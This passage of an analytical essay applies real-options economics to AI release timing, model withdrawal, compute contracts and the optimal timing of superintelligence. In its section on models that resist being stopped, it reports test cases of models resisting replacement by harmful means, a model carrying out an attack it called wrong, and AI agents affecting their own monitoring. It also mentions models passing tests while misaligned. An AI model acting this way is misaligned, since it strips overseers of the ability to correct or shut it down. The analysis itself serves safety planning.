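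Buhai also recommends certifying how reversible a company's releases are, using practical tests such as timing a rollback and checking whether the company can isolate the systems that depend on the model. These tests would give developers or regulators some evidence for estimating r, which they would otherwise mostly have to guess.

### Would the developer use the exit?

The formula 40 + 45r includes the chance that the developer detects misalignment and then fails to act. That chance may be larger than it looks. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that companies often value projects as if they could easily abandon them, and then don't abandon them.

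Projects are hard to end partly because nobody can prove that they have failed. If a new technology misses its targets, its supporters can reply that it needs more time, more money or a different market. Most business projects, unlike financial options, have no expiry date. The managers who run a project also tend to see more promise in it than the executives above them do, and their careers may depend on it. At one company that Adner and Levinthal spoke to, managers used the term "death row" for projects that kept surviving after the company had agreed to end them. A valuation that assumes such a company can easily end a project will be misleading.

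*Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), a reply in the same journal, argues that bad projects keep getting funding mainly in organizations that are regulated or not run for profit. It also argues that investors facing volatile returns should be free to choose when to act. Adner and Levinthal responded in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that their critics treated abandonment as an implementation problem, whereas a company has to give up some opportunities to make abandonment efficient.

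Continuing a project can be rational at each step even if the project as a whole loses money. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) draws attention to this kind of escalation when costs are sunk. Suppose a company has spent 90 on a product that will cost another 10 to finish and will then earn 20. It should finish the product, even though it will lose 80 overall. Similarly, a developer has already paid for training by the time it releases a model, so the model may be well worth running even if the whole project was a mistake.

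I think the argument applies more strongly to misaligned models than to ordinary projects. An incident shows only that a model misbehaved in one situation, and its developers can always suggest another patch. Adner and Levinthal discuss projects that disappoint their owners, but a misaligned model may be popular and profitable. The reply, which relies on companies' pursuit of profit, is also less reassuring here because much of the harm from a misaligned model falls on people outside the company.

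A model becomes harder to withdraw as users come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many other products depended on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are built into many applications, especially since a sudden shutdown could cause deaths in some industries.

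Suppose a rollback in the running case would disrupt users at a cost of c, whether or not the model is misaligned, and would avoid a loss of 450 if it is. If q is the probability of misalignment once a warning has arrived, the developer should withdraw the model when

450q > c.

If c is 45, the developer should withdraw the model when q is above 10%. If dependence on the model raises c to 225, the developer should wait until q is above 50%, and the harm may happen in the meantime. If c is above 450, the developer should not withdraw the model even when certain that it is misaligned. A good fallback keeps c low, so developers and their customers have a reason to maintain one even if nobody expects to need it.

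### A model that resists being stopped

A model can make its own withdrawal harder without trying to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned to its users can lead them to oppose its retirement.

A misaligned model might also resist withdrawal deliberately, because it usually can't pursue its goal, whatever that is, after its developer has shut it down. Anthropic's 2025 commitments describe fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement. The model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but it sometimes resorted to harmful ones when the scenario offered no ethical option. Because the scenarios were artificial, they give little indication of how often a model would resist in ordinary use.

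Newer Claude models express much less aversion to retirement than older ones, according to *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), an unfinished essay Fiora Starlight wrote on behalf of a small research lab. Starlight is not entirely reassured by this and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. What a model says about being shut down may also be a poor guide to what it would do. In AISI's replay study, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be wrong and then carried it out.

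Resistance lowers r, the chance that a rollback works when the model is misaligned. A developer that practises on well-behaved models may find that rollback almost always works, but r applies only to misaligned models. Suppose rollback would succeed with 90% of misaligned models that don't resist and with none of those that do. If more than about 21% of misaligned models would resist, r falls below 0.71.

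The danger is greatest where models work on the developer's own systems. Carlucci and colleagues consider a company whose AI agents can change its code and infrastructure, and may also be able to affect how models are monitored and trained. People could gradually lose the ability to reverse or halt those changes in time, without any single dramatic failure. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the shutdown controls, and the monitoring that would trigger a shutdown, out of the model's reach.

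### Stopping rules and outside authority

Adner and Levinthal propose preventing endless projects by setting milestones, deadlines and rules for continuing before a project starts. A company that follows such rules will sometimes drop a project just as it leads to an unexpected discovery. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend that AI developers decide in advance what would trigger restricting or withdrawing a model. They suggest using automatic triggers where a failure could spread quickly, while also letting people act when the triggers miss something.

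For an AI developer, the main drawback of a strict rule is that it will sometimes withdraw an aligned model. Suppose a rule raises r to 0.9, which makes deploying now worth 80.5. If a false alarm takes an aligned model out of use for all of period two, the developer loses the 80 it would have yielded. Deploying now is better than waiting only if the rule wrongly withdraws fewer than about 12% of aligned models. If the developer can clear the model and restore it halfway through the period, that limit rises to about 24%. Keeping the weights and an easy way to restart the model therefore reduces the developer's losses from false alarms under a strict rule.

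A rule doesn't help if the people who wrote it can set it aside when following it becomes expensive. OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts in April 2025 because other evidence looked good, and a company under commercial pressure will often be able to find such evidence. The rule would be harder to set aside if the decision belonged to someone who doesn't profit from the model, such as a regulator or an independent body with a contractual right to order a withdrawal.

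Governments can order a model withdrawn even without the wider power to halt AI development. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the same month the company had released it. But an outside authority can make mistakes or have other motives, which would add to the false alarms. It also depends on the developer for much of its information, and it can only order a withdrawal that the developer can still carry out.

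## Committing to compute in advance

A developer that holds back or withdraws a model still has to pay for the hardware it ordered to run it. Standard real options theory is a better fit for deciding how much to order than for decisions about release, because chips, data centres and electricity have prices and a buyer that orders too much bears much of the loss.

### How much a project should be worth

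Dixit and Pindyck's best-known result gives the value a project should reach before a firm pays for it. Let V be the value of a finished data centre and C the unrecoverable cost of building it. The net present value (NPV) rule is to build as soon as V exceeds C, but V changes unpredictably.

The result depends on the volatility σ, the interest rate ρ and the payout rate y. Volatility measures how much V moves in a year. At 20%, V ends the year within roughly 20% of its expected level about two times in three. The payout rate is the income a finished data centre earns each year as a share of its value. The developer forgoes this income while it waits. A risk-neutral owner expects a total return of ρ and receives y of it as income, so V grows at ρ − y on average.

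Write F(V) for the value of the right to build. This right earns no income, so its expected rise in value must equal the interest on it:

½σ²V²F″ + (ρ − y)VF′ = ρF.

The solution has the form F = AVᵇ, where A is a constant and b is the root above 1 of

½σ²b(b − 1) + (ρ − y)b − ρ = 0.

At the threshold, V*, the developer is indifferent between building and waiting, so F(V*) = V* − C. The slopes must also match, F′(V*) = 1, or the developer could do better by building slightly earlier or later. Together these conditions give b(V* − C) = V*, and therefore

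V* = b / (b − 1) × C.

Suppose the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4%. At 20% volatility, the equation for b reduces to b(b − 1) = 2, so b is 2 and the developer should wait to build until the data centre is worth twice its cost. At 40% volatility, b is about 1.37 and the threshold is about 3.7 times cost. A data centre that costs 10 billion and is worth 15 billion has an NPV of 5 billion, but at 20% volatility the right to build it later is worth 5.6 billion, so the developer should wait.

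A higher payout rate lowers the threshold, because the developer loses more income by waiting. At a payout rate of 12%, the data centre needs to be worth only 1.2 times its cost when volatility is 20%, and 1.8 times when it is 40%.

Data on ordinary firms support the direction of this result. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that American manufacturers invested less when uncertainty was higher. Pindyck and Solimano, in *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment*, compared countries and found a moderate effect in the predicted direction.

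The value of AI computing capacity is very uncertain. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in February that its compute bill would be around $600 billion, and raised the figure to $856 billion in July. Taken alone, the formula implies that developers facing this much uncertainty should wait until a project looks extremely profitable. Yet they have signed contracts worth $1.57 trillion, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026).

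### Why developers order early

The formula assumes that capacity is ready as soon as the developer pays for it. In 1996 the economists Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that a long delay between ordering and delivery can reverse the effect of uncertainty, so that a firm invests sooner when the future is less certain.

Suppose a data centre costs 100 and takes a year to build, and customers will need it only for the two years after that. If it is sure to earn 45 a year, it isn't worth building. Now suppose it will either earn 120 a year or lose 30 a year, with equal probability. The average is still 45, but the owner can leave it idle if demand is poor. Ignoring discounting, starting now is worth

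0.5 × 240 − 100 = 20.

A developer that waits a year to see demand gets only one year of income if demand is good, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (120 − 100) = 10. If construction were instant, it could wait and still collect both years of income, which would be worth 70. Starting early is better here because construction takes time.

*Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* reworks the 1996 model and finds that uncertainty still discourages investment if the delay is short. If the delay is long enough, the profit a firm requires before investing first rises with uncertainty and then falls. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, a firm with a sufficiently long delay and a discount rate of zero should choose the same date and size for its investment as it would if it knew the future. That is an extreme case, but it shows how much the usual investment threshold depends on quick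 delivery.

Developers also compete for capacity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what its revenue will be (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). If it orders too little, it may lose customers to competitors. Anthropic also warns that its largest cloud suppliers, which develop AI themselves, could put their own needs first.

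The running case shows how these delays compare with the risk of misalignment. Suppose the developer waits to learn the truth, and deploying in period two requires capacity costing 20, which the 80 does not yet take into account. If it orders the capacity in period one, it pays even if the model turns out to be misaligned, and waiting is worth

0.9 × 80 − 20 = 52.

If it orders only after learning that the model is aligned, waiting is worth 0.9 × (80 − 20) = 54, so being able to order late adds only 2. That advantage disappears if the price rises by more than about 11% in the meantime, or if the chance that no capacity is left exceeds about 4%. At a misalignment probability of 30%, those limits rise to 43% and 14%.

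A modest risk of misalignment is therefore a weak reason to order compute late when capacity is scarce. Ordering early gives the developer the option to train or deploy a model later, which is worth having even if it sometimes goes unused. Uncertain demand is usually a better reason to avoid large commitments, because it affects the value of the capacity even when every model is aligned.

### What different contracts let a developer undo

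A developer can secure the same chips under contracts that leave it with very different exits:

| Form of commitment | What the developer can undo | What it risks or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | It can sell the chips or change their use | It pays up front and bears any fall in resale value |
| Long lease | It can return the chips when the lease ends | It owes rent until then |
| Take-or-pay contract | It can use less capacity | It owes the minimum payment anyway |
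| Cancellable reservation | It can leave after giving notice | It usually pays more, and the seller may be able to leave too |

Resale and subletting can soften any of these, if the contract allows them. SpaceX, which builds its own AI models, owns large data centres and rents part of their capacity to Anthropic. In a prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX says it can use its computing resources for its own AI or give outside customers access. An owner that can do either loses less if one of its own models disappoints.

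A supplier can also take on some of the resale risk. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan for investors to buy about $36 billion of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom would support the chips' residual value for some of the lenders. This support works like an option to sell the chips at a minimum price, but it would protect lenders rather than the developer.

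Some contracts let a developer commit to one part of a project early and another part later. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic secures data-centre space early but defers orders for chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). This order follows from the theory if buildings and power take longer to arrange than chips, because the developer commits first to the slowest part and keeps its choice open on the part most likely to become outdated.

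### Commitments at the end of 2026

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to publish its main obligations. On 10 November it reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due from 2031 to 2045.

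These are signed agreements, but Anthropic may not end up paying the full amount. In a version of the filing from eight days earlier, $213.8 billion out of $895.4 billion depended on unmet conditions or came with termination rights. Many of those conditions concern the supplier. For example, $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its site.

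The terms of Anthropic's main cloud contracts vary widely. The first three rows below draw on *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the last draws on Cape Fear Advisors and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
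| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As above, or for any part that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

The SpaceX commitment looks about as large as the one to Google, but much less of it is binding. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would be out of both agreements by the end of May 2027 and would pay at most about $19 billion from the start of December.

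That exit has a drawback, because SpaceX can also use it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as writing that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported an original price of $1.25 billion a month. The companies have since enlarged the deal and postponed the earliest date either can give notice.

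Flexibility also costs money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, about half of its compute bill. It told investors that this capacity cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity, and named the expense as one of two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss. Anthropic did not disclose the premium, but if it was 25%, the company spent about $1 billion extra for flexibility.

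Anthropic bought this capacity to meet demand, not as a precaution against misalignment. Amodei has said that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is low. When demand exceeds that scenario, the company has to rent more compute at short notice. This is a reasonable response to uncertain demand, since the company gives up some profit in good years to reduce the risk of bankruptcy.

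Less is known about OpenAI, which has no public filing of its own. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, but the cancellation terms for most of the total are undisclosed. These amounts are face values and include some maximums that OpenAI may never reach. Scott (2026) reports that the Oracle contract runs for five years. The $856 billion figure that OpenAI gave investors in July is a spending projection, which it can revise without breaking a contract.

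The same tracker lists only $70.9 billion for Microsoft and $65.2 billion for Meta. Because it counts contracts, it leaves out data centres that companies build for themselves, so it can't show which developer has the most capacity at stake.

None of the exits in the table depends on whether a model is safe. If Anthropic found that its next model was misaligned, it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments. A developer could ask for a clause that suspends those payments when it holds back a model on safety grounds. In the running case, such a clause would be worth up to 2 on capacity costing 20. The developer might invoke the clause to escape a bad bargain, so the supplier would probably want an outside body to confirm the reason.

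### How a commitment affects release

A payment that a solvent developer can't recover shouldn't change its choice between deploying now and waiting. If the developer in the running case has already paid 20 for capacity, deploying now is worth 20 instead of 40 and waiting is worth 52 instead of 72, so waiting is still better by 32.

The choice can change if the developer might run out of money. Leave aside the cost of capacity again, and suppose the developer bears all the gains and losses in the running case. If waiting bankrupts it with probability q, and bankruptcy leaves it with nothing, waiting is worth

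72 × (1 − q).

This is less than the 40 from deploying now if q is above about 0.44. With the test that catches 60% of misaligned models, waiting is worth only 44.8 even without any bankruptcy risk, so a risk of about 11% is enough to make the developer release now. A developer with weak tests is therefore much more sensitive to financial pressure.

Release is better only for the developer in these cases. If the developer goes bankrupt, its chips and model weights will still exist, and a new owner could deploy the model once it proved to be aligned. Society as a whole would then keep much of the 72, although the new owner might be less careful.

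Debt can favour early release even when waiting could not bankrupt a company, because its owners can't lose more than their stake in it. Suppose a developer has assets of 300 and no debt. If its model is misaligned, the harm wipes out those assets, so deploying now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60 to the owners, who would still prefer to wait for 72. If the developer also owes 200, the owners have only 100 to lose, and deploying now is worth 90 − 10 = 80 to them. They would release at once and leave the developer's lenders and victims with the rest of the loss. The victims could not necessarily rely on insurance either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

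Anthropic does not look close to the bankruptcy threshold. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, the price announced in Anthropic (2026), raising about $79 billion before fees. The two sums together are about three times what its commitments require in the first year. With no revenue and no other costs, it could meet those commitments for roughly two years if the payments after the first year were evenly spread.

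The pressure is likely to grow later in the decade. Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, compared with annualized revenue of about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. By June 2026, the company had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

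The cash position reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) is strong enough that Anthropic could afford to delay one model. Delaying several in a row while its older models lost customers would be harder to afford. The company may face such choices soon. In November it told investors that it might imminently reach a threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Rijo reports that reaching it would trigger additional safety rules, while the compute commitments run for almost two more decades.

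A developer can also feel pressure from missed revenue targets long before it runs out of cash. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at almost $50 billion a year, not the roughly $70 billion that had circulated among investors. Much of the gap came from different ways of counting sales, but shares in companies that sell computing capacity fell that day, including Oracle's by 6% and CoreWeave's by 8%. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) caution in *Adding It Up* that the order of events doesn't prove the report caused the fall.

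If investors see a delayed model as a similar disappointment, the developer's suppliers could find it harder to borrow, and the developer could get its capacity later or pay more for it. Anthropic warned in its November filing that it depends on its suppliers' financing in this way. Some suppliers may be less exposed. Oracle, for example, said in late November that it had secured all the funding it needed for its OpenAI contract.

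A company's legal form may give it more room to resist financial pressure. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors can therefore defend a costly delay, but the duty doesn't require one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and reads it as ruling out a slowdown that rivals don't join.

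### Using the capacity for something else

A sunk payment doesn't affect the choice between deploying now and deploying later, but it can make a developer more willing to deploy a risky model at all. Suppose again that deployment in period two requires capacity costing 20. A developer that hasn't bought the capacity should deploy only if the probability of misalignment, p, is below about 10.3%, where 80 × (1 − p) − 500p equals 20. Once it has paid, the limit rises to about 14%, as in the original running case.

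This happens only if the capacity would otherwise sit idle. If the developer could earn 20 by using it for something else, deploying the model would again cost it 20, and the limit would return to 10.3%. The option to switch therefore reduces the pressure to release. It also makes early orders safer, because the developer can recover part of the cost if its model turns out to be misaligned.

Anthropic is better placed to switch than a company whose hardware can do only one job, because it has built software that distributes its work across several kinds of chips and cloud services. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers. If it stopped training a model, it could use some of those chips to serve customers with older models it trusts more. During a shortage like the one in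 the third quarter, this could also reduce how much expensive short-term capacity it has to rent.

But the alternative uses may lose their value when the developer needs them. If one company's model disappoints, others may want to rent its chips, but if an incident made people doubt all frontier models, several developers might lose customers and try to sublet capacity at the same time. A resale estimate based on today's shortage would then be much too high.

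Safety research doesn't depend on customers in the same way, though it brings in no money to pay the suppliers. Suppose the developer in the running case used its spare capacity in period one to improve its test, so that it caught 80% of misaligned models instead of 60%. Waiting would then be worth 54.8 instead of 44.8, a gain that would recover half the cost of the capacity if it cost 20. The gain depends on researchers being able to use that much computing power and finishing the research before period two. The developer would also have to avoid using the untrusted model for it.

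## How long to delay when safety research lowers the risk

In the running case so far, a developer that waits can find out whether its model is misaligned but can't do anything about it. Real developers can also use the time to retrain the model or build better safeguards, so a delay can reduce the risk itself.

Suppose safety research in period one halves the probability of misalignment, from 10% to 5%. How much this adds to the value of waiting depends on what the developer learns in the meantime:

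| What the developer learns | Value of waiting without the research | With the research | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 51 | 29 |
| The result of the 60% test | 44.8 | 58.4 | 13.6 |
| The truth | 72 | 76 | 4 |

Even a developer that learns nothing should now wait, because waiting is worth 51 and deploying at once is worth 40. Cutting the probability of misalignment by 31% would have been enough to justify waiting. The research adds least when the developer learns whether its model is misaligned, because it would never deploy a misaligned model anyway, so the only benefit is that it discards fewer models. Developers with poor tests therefore have the most to gain from research that makes models safer.

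The running case has only two periods, so it can't show how long a delay should last. Finding that length requires a model in which the risk falls gradually.

### Launch risk and background risk

Damon Binder published a simple model of this kind in 2021. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes it as a trade-off between the risk that builds up while people wait and the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Waiting is risky because other catastrophes can happen in the meantime, and an aligned superintelligence might have helped prevent them.

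Let b be the yearly rate of such catastrophes and p the probability that a launch would go wrong. The chance that humanity survives until year t and then launches successfully is

e^(−bt) × (1 − p).

If safety research reduces p at a continuous rate g, one more year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about gp. It also exposes humanity to the background risk, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is b(1 − p). The two are equal when the launch risk has fallen to

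p = b / (g + b).

If b is 0.1% a year and g is 10%, humanity should launch when the risk has fallen to about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, reaching that level takes 39 years. A government that expected a war to destroy it might use a much higher b. With b at 1% a year, it would launch at a risk of 9%, even though everyone else would do better to wait.

### The cost of delay in lives

Bostrom counts ordinary deaths instead of extinction. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and an aligned superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

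The average person alive today has about 40 years left, so Bostrom sets the death rate before launch, m₀, at 1/40 a year. After a successful launch, better medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. This rate, m₁, is about 1/1,400 a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

If the choice were now or never, launching would increase life expectancy whenever 1,400 × (1 − p) was more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. But this comparison, like the NPV rule in the dam example, wrongly leaves out the option of launching later. With a starting risk of 50% and g at 0.1, launching today gives people an average of 700 more years, while launching in nine and a half years gives them 899.

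To find the best date, Bostrom adds the years people can expect to live before launch to those they can expect afterwards:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−gt)) / m₁,

where p₀ is the risk today. At the best date, a slightly longer wait neither raises nor lowers this total. Setting its derivative to zero gives

gp = m₀(1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is the reduction in launch risk from another year of research. The right side is the cost of that year. Some people who would have survived the launch die while waiting for it, though the year they live in the meantime counts slightly in favour of waiting. Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

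p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (g + m₀).

If the risk is already below p*, the best choice is to launch at once. Otherwise the delay is ln(p₀/p*) / g years. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Rate at which risk falls (g) | Launch when risk is at or below | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | 0 |
| 0.03 | 44% | 4.1 |
| 0.05 | 32% | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 |
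| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9 |

The delay is short when research is either very slow or very fast. If it is very slow, people die while the launch risk barely changes, so there is little point in waiting. Very fast research soon makes the risk so low that waiting longer would lose more lives than it would save. The longest delay in the table is about 9.6 years, at a rate of 0.08.

The formula matches the one in Bostrom's appendix, but the tables there define progress as the fraction of risk removed each year. Removing 10% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.105 and gives a delay of 9.4 years, while removing 50% a year corresponds to 0.693 and gives 3.9 years. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on the forum LessWrong, the entry for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year is 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

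A launch would not save 62 million lives in its first year, because new medicines take years to test and distribute, but this lag barely changes the risk at which to launch. If death rates stayed the same for ten years after a successful launch, that risk (with g at 0.1) would fall only from 19.4% to 19.3%, because delaying the launch would still delay the medicines by just as much.

How long people have left to live matters much more. With a starting risk of 50% and g at 0.1, someone who expects to live another 10 years would want to launch within a month, while someone who expects another 60 would want to wait 13 years. Bostrom points out this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

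The result also depends on how people value the extra years. Bostrom adds three changes one after another: discounting later years at 3%, making life after launch twice as good, and valuing extra years less in a life that is already long. For a starting risk of 50%, the best delay changes as follows:

| Assumptions | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
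|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | Launch now | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years discounted | Never launch | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years also worth less in a long life | Launch now | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

With fast safety progress, the best delay is always between three and four years. With little or no progress, the best choice can switch between launching now and never launching. For example, a 3% discount rate reduces the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years expected without a launch to about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as no launch, so a 50% chance of death is too high. If life after launch is twice as good, launching becomes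 the better choice again.

### Reaching capability first, then pausing

Safety research may not progress steadily. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have built one, they can test and adjust it and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore assumes a burst of progress at that point, with risk falling at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year. He assumes risk then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

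Under this schedule, the risk falls by 48% in the first 1.3 years. It then falls by 5% a year, which removes only 23% of the remaining risk over the next five years. If the system already exists and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan in the slower version is to pause for 1.3 years and then launch at a risk of 26%.

Bostrom calculates the best pause for each combination of eight versions of the schedule and seven starting risks. In the model, some pause is best in 44 of these 56 cases, and in 32 of those 44 the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed phases does. The pause lengths therefore mostly reflect the schedule Bostrom chose, and nobody has data on how quickly safety research would advance at that stage.

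If developers can also build the system sooner, doing so is often optimal in the model. Bostrom sums up the advice to build quickly and then pause before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, the system would normally arrive in five years, the starting risk is 20%, and research before it arrives would remove 10% of that risk each year. The best plan is to build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the risk at launch to 10.5%. If the system arrived on schedule and developers paused for the optimal 3.6 months, the risk would be only 8.2%, but people would have to wait four more years.

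The model also assumes that no catastrophe can happen until the developers launch the system. But the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased model. If unreleased systems can do serious harm, building a capable system early is riskier than Bostrom's model implies. One version of his model accounts for some of this danger by doubling death rates once the system exists, which shortens the best pauses.

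### Pausing until the tests look good

In the models above, the decision-maker knows the risk at every date. Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who has to estimate it from tests. When the system first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Research then lowers the risk on the same schedule as before. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, the developers run a new test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

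The average risk falls from 50% at the start to 40% at the first test. By Bayes's rule, a pass lowers this estimate to 24% and a fail raises it to 64%. One test can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but a very dangerous system will fail repeatedly.

The best plan is therefore a rule that bases the launch date on the results of safety research. In one version, the average delay is about five months for a system with an initial risk of 1% and five and a half years for one with an initial risk of 99%.

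Testing can make the decision-maker more or less cautious. In the same version, it lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results justify launching earlier. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight versions, by at most 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gain partly to the weak and infrequent tests in the model. The gain could be even smaller for a system that recognises tests and behaves well in them, since it would pass more often than its actual risk warrants.

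### Whose lives count

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people who are alive today. He showed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that very long delays can be best for humanity if they reduce the risk of extinction, but in the 2026 paper he leaves that perspective for later work.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls this restriction a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown the paper's reckless conclusions. He objects that many people care about future generations, and that hardly anyone would accept a high risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live a thousand years. He also thinks nobody should take that gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and the paper never mentions consent.

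Anyone who gives future generations substantial weight should wait much longer than Bostrom's figures suggest. Suppose the formula included future generations, and their existence counted for as much in total as 1,400 more years of life for everyone alive today. With a starting risk of 50% and g at 0.1, the best delay would rise from 9.5 to about 17.5 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 9%. If only humanity's survival counted, Binder's formula would give a delay of 39 years at a background risk of 0.1% a year.

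Commenters on LessWrong raised similar objections. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago. Bostrom replied that the paper's perspective was not necessarily the right one, but could be part of a more complex view. He also argued that voters and governments care little about people who might live in the distant future. The commenter disagreed, citing climate policy and plans for storing nuclear waste. Another commenter cited a survey in which participants did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

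Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations" and lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

These limits address part of Haggstrom's complaint, but the comparison with surgery is still misleading. A surgical patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life, whereas a failed launch would also kill people who had refused the risk and prevent all later generations from existing.

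### Danger from staying and danger from advancing

Bostrom's model has a single launch, but developers release a series of increasingly capable systems. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies how quickly a developer should move through such a series.

Gan's model begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. In between, the developer divides its computing capacity among customers, capabilities research, and safety research. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

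The danger comes from two sources. State hazard is danger that accrues with time spent at a capability level, because a model in use has more chances to cause a catastrophe the longer it runs. Step hazard is danger that accrues with each advance to a higher level, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Gan combines them as

monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability level, h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of progress, speed is the monthly gain in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves both hazards.

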